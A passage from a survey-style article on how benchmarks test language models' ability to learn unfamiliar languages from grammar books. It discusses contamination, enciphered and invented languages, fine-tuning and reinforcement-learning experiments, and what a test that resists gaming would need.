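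Leaks may matter less for large models. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) applied a contamination detector to many models and found much lower scores for the largest ones. It conjectures that large models rely more on generalisation, whether or not they have seen the test data. However, a low score does not prove that the data was absent from training.

Whether familiarity with a type of puzzle should count as a leak is also debatable, since human contestants practise on past papers and nobody objects. Angulo and colleagues argue that earlier exposure is contamination only when it lets a model reach the score without the ability the score is supposed to measure. Practice that mostly taught a model how such puzzles work is a problem for the claim that it can learn new languages, but not for the claim that it is good at puzzles.

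Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a second benchmark from the same field as a check. If a new model does much better on Olympiad puzzles but no better at translating from a grammar book, it may have learned the format of the puzzles rather than a general way of learning languages.

### Whether a new mixture of known features is new

Camlang avoids these problems with published languages, but each of its grammatical features exists in some natural language. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the more natural a combination of features is, the more common it tends to be, and so the less novel.

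Their feature-by-feature comparison also covered many smaller languages. Among those with at least 50 features to compare, the closest to Camlang was Mansi, a language of Siberia, which matched it on 68%. Mansi matched its closest natural language, its relative Nenets, on 77%, and Ainu, an unrelated language of Japan, on 69%. By this measure, Camlang resembles Mansi about as much as some unrelated natural languages do. However, the measure weights all features equally and ignores vocabulary.

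Nearly all of Camlang's words are invented, so a model cannot recall translations. The grammar is less new. A model that already knows how vowel harmony works in Turkish only has to learn which Camlang vowels go together, and the grammar book describes the rules in terms that linguists use for many other languages. The student who took the test had the same advantage. This seems acceptable for testing whether a model can learn a language from a description, because people also draw on languages they know when they learn a new one. However, Camlang cannot show whether a model could learn a type of grammar that no linguist has described.

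The English originals of the test questions are also public, so a model that recognises "cat" and "another continent" might recall the original question about how an animal could get there. The official answers are not public, but models already answer the English questions very well without them.

Models have already seen older constructed languages in training, and later models will know them better if developers train on the collection by Jeong and colleagues. It contains 321,000 vocabulary entries, and 430,000 translated sentences in languages other than Esperanto, and is intended for training models as well as testing them.

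### Secrecy, fresh versions and ciphers

The three main ways to keep a language unfamiliar are to withhold the materials, to generate new versions for each test, and to encipher a real language.

Liu and colleagues kept Camlang's full grammar book and dictionary secret, but to test OpenAI's models they had to send both to the company. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that testing through a commercial interface risks exposing the data. Whether a company trains on the materials it receives depends on its terms and practices, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it has done so. Researchers can avoid the risk by running open models on their own computers, but this excludes many of the strongest models.

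The Camlang paper also reveals part of the language. It analyses several words in detail and prints one of the 47 questions in full, with a gloss, the meanings of the words and the correct answer. This is far too little to teach a model Camlang, but each further publication would add to the material available.

Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the materials for mistakes. Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss having a trusted third party run private tests for everyone, but object that this limits how often developers can test, puts open-source projects at a disadvantage, and may require companies to hand over their models' weights. The 2026 international problems avoided some of these difficulties because they only had to stay secret until the contest. But each set of problems can be used this way only once, and next year's may be harder or easier.

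Khouja and colleagues can publish their method and still draw new random spellings to make fresh versions of most puzzles. If a set of versions leaks, they can replace it, except for the few puzzles whose rules allow hardly any alternatives. According to the paper's ethics statement, the disguised versions are not publicly available, although the conference version of the paper links to public repositories for the project.

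The greater weakness is that the disguise barely changes the English half of the puzzle. A model that has memorised the puzzle about Welsh could recognise it from "A doctor went to Wales" and recall how Welsh sentences work, though it would still have to match the new spellings to their meanings. In the no-context control, GPT-4o could rarely produce complete disguised answers from memory, but this did not test whether remembered rules help when the examples are present.

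Ciphers go further, since experimenters can encipher sentences that have never been in a puzzle and use a different key for each one. The danger is that a model might undo the cipher. In theory this takes surprisingly little text. If a cipher replaces each letter with another, the length at which only one sensible reading remains is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\log_2(\text{number of possible keys})}{\text{redundancy per letter}}$$

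Redundancy measures how much more predictable real text is than random letters. English has 26 letters, so there are 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits. The redundancy of English is about 3.2 bits per letter. Dividing 88 by 3.2 gives *n* ≈ 28 letters, so in principle a single sentence can be enough to determine the key. Longer messages are much easier to decipher in practice, and the calculation assumes a solver who knows the language well.

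The cipher is easiest to undo for the languages that models know best, such as French, which are also the ones that most need disguising. In the *Rashid* experiments, models failed to decode the disguised languages, even with instructions. Experimenters should repeat that check with each new model, especially if it can write and run code, because programs that break simple ciphers are widely available.

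Al-Lawati and colleagues add that models may get around such disguises because developers have already trained them on disguised text. They argue that releasing more of this text makes the problem worse. Changing the key each time would stop a model from learning one particular substitution, but not from getting better at deciphering in general.

### Datasets that models can read but not learn from

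Any published text may end up in training data, so Al-Lawati and colleagues propose in a May 2026 position paper that test makers stop releasing questions as text. They want "contamination-resistant" datasets, whose questions a model can answer but cannot usefully be trained on.

Their proposal relies on how a transformer processes text. At each layer, the model calculates two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which helps to determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. Once the model has stored these, it no longer needs the original text to continue writing. Ordinary training does need the text, because the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. The test maker would therefore release the following for each question:

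$$\left(\{K^{(l)}_{1:t},\, V^{(l)}_{1:t}\}_{l=1}^{L},\; h^{(L-1)}_{t},\; Y\right)$$

Here *K* and *V* are the keys and values for all *t* tokens of the question at each of the model's *L* layers. The vector *h* is the model's internal state at the last token, just before the final layer, and *Y* is the correct answer in plain text.

Recovering the questions from such a dataset should be impractical, but a model should give roughly the same answers as it would to the original text. Evaluators should also be able to convert the data for use with other models. Test makers would encode the questions with one widely used "anchor" model, and evaluators would mathematically translate the stored numbers into a form that the tested model can use. Earlier research suggests that different models represent text similarly enough for this to be possible.

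Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Attackers can reconstruct the input from the numbers stored for some models, though the designs of many newer models make this much harder. Other researchers cannot read the questions to check their quality. The method works only for transformers and is poorly suited to conversations. With Llama 2 7B, it also needs 50 gigabytes to store 100,000 tokens, about the length of the longer abridgement of the Kalamang book. Compression could reduce this to 350 megabytes by discarding more than 99% of the data.

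In tests with unfamiliar languages, a single wrong letter can change a suffix, so errors from compression or conversion could do more harm than in a test of general knowledge. These tests are also partly meant to measure how well a model reads the grammar book, but the stored numbers reflect how the anchor model read it. A poor score might therefore be due to the anchor model rather than the model being tested.

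Publishing the answers is risky too. In a test of translation into Camlang, the answers would be Camlang sentences, and a large collection of them would reveal much about the language. A developer could apparently also cheat by keeping the stored numbers fixed and training the model to produce the published answers from them. The proposal is therefore more convincing as protection against accidental copying than against deliberate training. It also doesn't protect a grammar that is already public.

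### How the designs compare

The table rates each design against four kinds of leak. "Blocked" means the design rules out the leak, "reduced" means it makes the leak less likely or less useful, and "open" means it offers little or no protection. These ratings are judgements, because few of the leaks have been measured for language tests.

The table does not cover cases where a model finds answers during the test, because whether it can do so depends on how the evaluator runs the test. Angulo and colleagues point out that a benchmark's maker cannot rule out such cases in advance, so evaluators need to report whether the model had web access and check the record of what it did.

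| Design | Memorised test items | Published texts about the language | Knowledge of related languages | Practice on the same type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real language with a public grammar, such as Kalamang | Reduced | Open | Reduced | Open |
| Published Olympiad puzzles | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Olympiad puzzles used before publication | Blocked | Open | Open | Open |
| Disguised versions of published puzzles | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Open |
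| Real language with a new cipher for each item | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Open |
| Published constructed languages, such as Klingon | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Invented language kept secret, such as Camlang | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Open |
| Artificial language generated for each test | Blocked | Blocked | Reduced | Open |
| Real language in a contamination-resistant dataset | Reduced | Open | Open | Open |

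## Whether a model can be trained or equipped to pass

A model cannot have memorised questions about a language generated for a single test, but it may still have practised by training on thousands of similar tasks.

### Leakage and practice

Leakage gives a model information about the test language or the test questions, while practice gives it experience of the same kind of task in other languages. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) similarly distinguishes, for ordinary benchmarks, between training on the test questions and training on the wording of the instructions or on related data, such as the practice questions that come with many benchmarks.

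ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, shows how practice can affect a secret test. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that links them and applies it to a new grid. Only the organisers have the official test puzzles, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that models now "overfit" to them. In one check, the prompt gave the grids as digits and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model used the correct ARC colours for those digits in its reasoning. It had evidently trained on a lot of ARC material, though the organisers cannot tell whether its developers intended this. Some contestants practise on purpose. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that one winning team generated 103,000 synthetic puzzles.

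Practice can teach a general skill, so it doesn't necessarily invalidate the test. A student who has solved many old Olympiad problems may have learned to look for pairs of sentences that differ in one word, which works in any language. A model might instead learn something narrower, such as how to apply one particular set of rules. Researchers can check by testing the model on languages whose grammar differs from what it practised. If it does better than it did before practising, it has learned something general.

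### Practice on enciphered French

*Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* includes such a test. Given dictionary entries and grammar rules but no extra training, GPT-4o-mini correctly translated 9.5% of the English phrases into enciphered French and Latin. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot then fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 examples, most of which included the full reasoning from rule to answer.

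Half the examples used enciphered French and half used the version that runs backwards. Each example had its own random cipher. The researchers paraphrased the grammar passages so that the model would not train on the wording used in the test, and they left out Latin. The training began with seven "courses" of increasing difficulty, from plural nouns to clauses such as "the broken crosses that we buried". The model then went through a final mixed set four times.

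Average accuracy rose to 62.9%. It went from 13.0% to 87.7% on the ten French types but stayed at 0.75% on the four Latin types. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at several stages.

| What the model had to produce | Before | Course 1 | Courses 1–3 | Courses 1–5 | Courses 1–7 | After final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun (course 1) | 66 | 83 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
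| Verb form (course 3) | 20 | 27 | 64 | 62 | 71 | 76 |
| Verb and plural noun (course 4) | 8 | 7 | 26 | 70 | 75 | 91 |
| Clause with participle agreement (course 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 | 90 |
| Latin sentence, average of 4 types (no course) | 0.8 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

In most cases, the model improved on a type of phrase only after a course had covered it. Five courses on French nouns, adjectives and verbs did not improve its participle agreement. Training on complex phrases helped with simple ones more than the reverse. A model trained only on courses 5 and 7 got 92% of plural nouns right, but it had practised plural nouns in the phrases from those courses.

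The Latin result could mean only that those sentences were too hard for GPT-4o-mini, which got almost none of them right before training. Translation from Latin into English is more informative because the model started with higher accuracy. Its average accuracy across all the prompts fell from 10.25% to 1.33%, so the training had made the model worse at a language with a different grammar.

Marmonier and colleagues also checked that the model hadn't learned to break the ciphers. A model that could turn the text back into French could produce the plural of *cheval* without the rule, so it should do well when the prompt contains examples but no rules. After the training, the model scored only 1.4% with such prompts, slightly less than before. The researchers also gave some of the items to GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which all failed to decipher them, though later models might succeed.

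The model did learn one shortcut. When it translated plural nouns into English with only dictionary entries and no written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 0% to 81%, even though the prompt contained nothing about how the language forms plurals. The model had probably learned that phrases of this type are always plural and begin with "the". This was unintended, and the researchers could detect it only because they had included prompts without rules or examples.

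This experiment is the clearest evidence on practice because the ciphers ensured that the model had never seen the words it had to produce, so leakage cannot explain its improvement in French. The Latin items show that the model had not become very good at learning languages from rules, although tests on French-based languages alone would have suggested that it had. But the training covered just two grammars, one a mirror image of the other, and more varied practice might have carried over further.

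### Rewarding good translations

The researchers suggested reinforcement learning as an alternative. In this kind of training, a model produces its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tried it with two small models. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar book. The model wrote several translations of the same sentence, and each received its chrF score as a reward, $r_i$. The training then made translations more likely or less likely according to

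$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that sentence. A translation therefore only has to beat the model's other attempts.

The training languages were four varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, and seven languages with published grammars. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on the reference translations. They then tested the models on two other Romansh varieties and five unrelated languages (Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin). The table shows chrF scores for Qwen3 4B.

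| Training | Romansh varieties in training | Other Romansh varieties | Five unrelated languages | Same five, no material in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 13.4 |
| Fine-tuning on reference translations | 60.2 | 54.6 | 9.2 | 13.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.6 | 47.9 | 26.8 | 11.9 |

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern as in the French experiment. It helped most with the practised languages and their close relatives. It halved the average score on unrelated languages, although the model gained three points on Kalamang. Reinforcement learning raised the scores for all five unrelated languages. Without the teaching material, the model's average was slightly lower than before training, so it had learned to use the material better rather than learning the languages themselves. The other model, Llama 3.2 3B, gained about 10 points on these languages with the material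 and 4 without it, so some of its improvement did not depend on the material.

This is good evidence that practice can teach something general, but the skill seems to have little to do with grammar. Šnajdr and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the material removed from both the training and test prompts. For translation into Kalamang, the score was 34.6 with all the material, 33.2 without the grammar passages, 27.3 without the translated sentences and 26.3 without the dictionary. The reward may be partly responsible, since chrF gives most of the credit to a word with the correct stem but the wrong ending. Nobody seems to have tried the same training with a reward for exact matches.

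The five languages may have grammar the model has already seen, even though they come from different families. Unrelated languages often share features such as word order, and the researchers did not choose the test languages for features missing from the training set.

### Practice on generated languages

Practice can be far more varied if a program generates the languages. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer with 300 million parameters without any human language. Every training sequence came from a different random "language", a small network of a few dozen connected nodes whose values change from step to step according to randomly chosen equations. At each step, the program reads eight of the nodes as ones or zeros to make one byte, the unit in which computers store text. Some nodes change only every few steps, so that distant parts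 of a sequence are related, as in real text.

The model was never given the same language twice, so it could predict the next byte only by working out the current language from the preceding text. The researchers then gave it Wikipedia text in six languages. Guessing at random gives a loss of eight bits per byte. After a million bytes of text, the model's loss was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language, with no change to its weights.

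The model had no words to remember, so this is strong evidence that practice on invented languages can teach a general ability to find patterns in real ones. It extends the finding of Akyürek and colleagues, whose small transformers learned random languages of the same kind as those in their training. But the model only predicts text, with no access to meanings, and cannot translate. A million bytes is also far more text than an Olympiad puzzle provides. The researchers chose their generator's settings by checking how well the resulting models handled natural language, so real text had some influence on the training.

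*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a network trained on many small artificial grammars. Some of the grammars had words meaning "repeat this *n* times", like the words for "twice" and "three times" in the colour language described earlier. The network could learn a new word of this kind for any number from two to eight, the range covered in training, but not for nine or one. The longer output might explain the failure with nine, but not the failure with one, where the network only had to copy a word once. Within the training range, it was less accurate on longer outputs, which were also rarer in training.

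A person who understood "repeat" would not stop at eight. The network was trained on an enormous number of grammars, but they all varied within the same limits, and so did its skill. How much a model learns from practice therefore seems to depend more on how much the languages differ than on how many there are.

### Old puzzles and output settings

Fine-tuning on past puzzles brought no gain in the *IOL-AI Challenge*, a contest for models that could run on one modest graphics processor in 30 minutes. The contest drew 731 submissions from 46 teams. Sánchez and colleagues measured the effect of each technique by comparing runs by the same team with and without it. The models were small and the contest lasted a month, so the finding may not apply to a large laboratory with more time and data.

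Adjusting how the models produced their answers did help. The best entry scored 19.8 on the automatic measure, compared with 9.4 for the organisers' baseline, which used the same model. Its makers and other leading teams turned off a setting that discourages a model from repeating characters, because words in these languages often repeat them. Taking the most common of several answers raised scores by about two points on average, while asking for the answer in a strict data format lowered them by almost five.

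Some of these changes are fair, since a model shouldn't lose marks because of a setting that suits English. But although the automatic score had doubled, the human jury gave the best entry 5.9 points out of 100, so the system still could not solve the problems. Models can also be equipped with tools, although search tools did not help the 2025 models with Camlang.

### Moving the grammar book out of the prompt

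A developer can also train a model on the teaching material. Two methods tested on the Kalamang book do this without using the benchmark's answers. Researchers designed them to avoid reprocessing a long book for every question, not to beat the test.

*Cartridges* trains a compact substitute for the book and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A "cartridge" is a small set of keys and values, which a transformer normally stores for every token of a prompt. The developer trains them until the model behaves as if the book were in its prompt.

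The training material comes from a process called self-study. The model receives a short passage from the book and a general instruction, such as to ask a question about it or summarise it. It then holds a conversation with itself about the passage. Next, the developer adjusts the cartridge *Z* so that the model predicts each word *x* of the conversation in the same way with the cartridge as it did with the passage *c*:

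$$\min_Z \sum_{i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\,p(x_i \mid c,\, x_{<i})\;\|\;p_Z(x_i \mid x_{<i})\,\big)$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is the conversation so far, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

The full Kalamang book has 484,000 tokens in this version, nearly four times what the 8-billion-parameter Llama model can take in at once. The model scored up to 11.0 chrF points higher with a cartridge made from the whole book than with as much of the book as fit in the prompt. It did about as well with the cartridge as with a 60,000-token version that the benchmark's makers had cut down by hand. Making a cartridge took about half an hour on eight high-end processors.

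*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) trains the book's content into the model's weights. A model splits the book into small units, such as single rules or word meanings. It then selects units that belong together and writes a translation question that needs them, using three real questions as a guide to the format. The model answers with only those units in its prompt, and is then trained to give the same answer without them. The method generated 16,000 questions from a shortened version of the book.

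For translation from Kalamang into English, Qwen3 8B scored 15.9 on chrF with no help, 19.1 with a cartridge and 24.5 after SIEVE. The SIEVE paper says in one place that SIEVE can match the result of having the book in the prompt, and in another that both methods fall short of it. The comparison between the two methods is also uncertain, because cartridges scored 33.5 on the same benchmark in their own paper, which used a different model and training set-up.

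After either kind of training, Kalamang is no longer a new language to the system. The test then measures how well the training stored the book and how well the system can use what it stored, so the score no longer shows what the model can learn from a prompt. Users who need translations may not care about the difference, whether the language is Kalamang or the Klingon that Jeong and colleagues taught a model through fine-tuning. The model still uses in-context learning earlier, when it reads passages and answers questions about them, but the final score measures this only indirectly.

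### What a test that is hard to game would need

These results suggest five requirements for a test: a fresh language for each run, grammatical types that developers could not have trained the model on, a no-context control, separate conditions for rules and examples, and a matched human group. None of the tests described so far meets all five. The enciphered-French experiment comes close but has no human participants.

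Using a new language for each test prevents developers from storing the material in advance. A cipher produces one easily but leaves the grammar unchanged. Inventing a whole language by hand takes far longer, as the repeated trial translations for Camlang show. *ConlangCrafter* (2025) automates much of this work by having a language model design the sounds, then the grammar, then the vocabulary, and revise the description to remove contradictions. Taguchi and Sproat point out that three languages a model created differed a good deal, and that one used case prefixes, which are very rare. Someone still has to check that each language is consistent and that its questions have only one correct answer. Two languages are also seldom equally hard, so scores from different runs can't be compared directly. Evaluators would have to use several languages each time or test old and new models on the same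 language.

**Withheld grammatical types** exposed the limits of practice on French. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about its own puzzles and recommends that secret test items differ in kind from the public ones. For languages, this could mean publishing practice material in which suffixes mark case and testing on a language that marks it by changing vowels. However, a type stops being useful once the questions become public, and designers have to guess which types developers have used for practice. A very unusual type may also simply be hard, which would make the score a poor guide to how the model would do on ordinary languages.

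**A no-context control** is the easiest check to run, since its prompts are short and it needs no new questions. It would catch a model that had learned the Kalamang book in training, because that model could translate with nothing in the prompt. It doesn't reliably catch a model that has practised this kind of task. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3 4B did no better on the control than before, although its score with the material in the prompt had risen by more than eight points. *Load-Bearing Context* uses a finer version that deletes single examples and tracks which questions depend on them, but someone must work out those links for every puzzle.

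**Separate conditions for rules and examples** show what a model has learned to use. In practice, this means giving the same dictionary entries every time and adding rules, examples, both or neither. The cost is in the number of prompts and questions. Marmonier and colleagues turned 1,400 items into 33,600 prompts by varying the material, the direction and whether the model reasoned. Small differences also need many questions to detect. For two conditions with different questions and accuracy near 50%, the number of questions needed in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* is roughly

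$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{d^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 390 questions per condition, compared with 47 in the whole Camlang test. Asking the same questions in every condition would usually reduce the number needed.

**A matched human group** helps to show whether a model scored low because of its own weakness or because the language is hard. On the 2026 Olympiad problems, the parts that students found harder also tended to be harder for models, with a rank correlation of 0.57. This is the most demanding requirement, because people need the same materials as the model and enough time to use them. At the Camlang student's pace of about 11 minutes a question, 390 questions would take one person more than 70 hours. Researchers would have to divide the questions among many participants, and people who have just read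 the rules cannot then be tested without them.

The group's experience also matters, because beginners are a poor match for a model that has practised on thousands of puzzles. Olympiad contestants may be a better match. The international contest already brings them together and has a jury to mark their work, so adding models is comparatively easy. But the contest takes place only once a year, and its individual part has only five problems.
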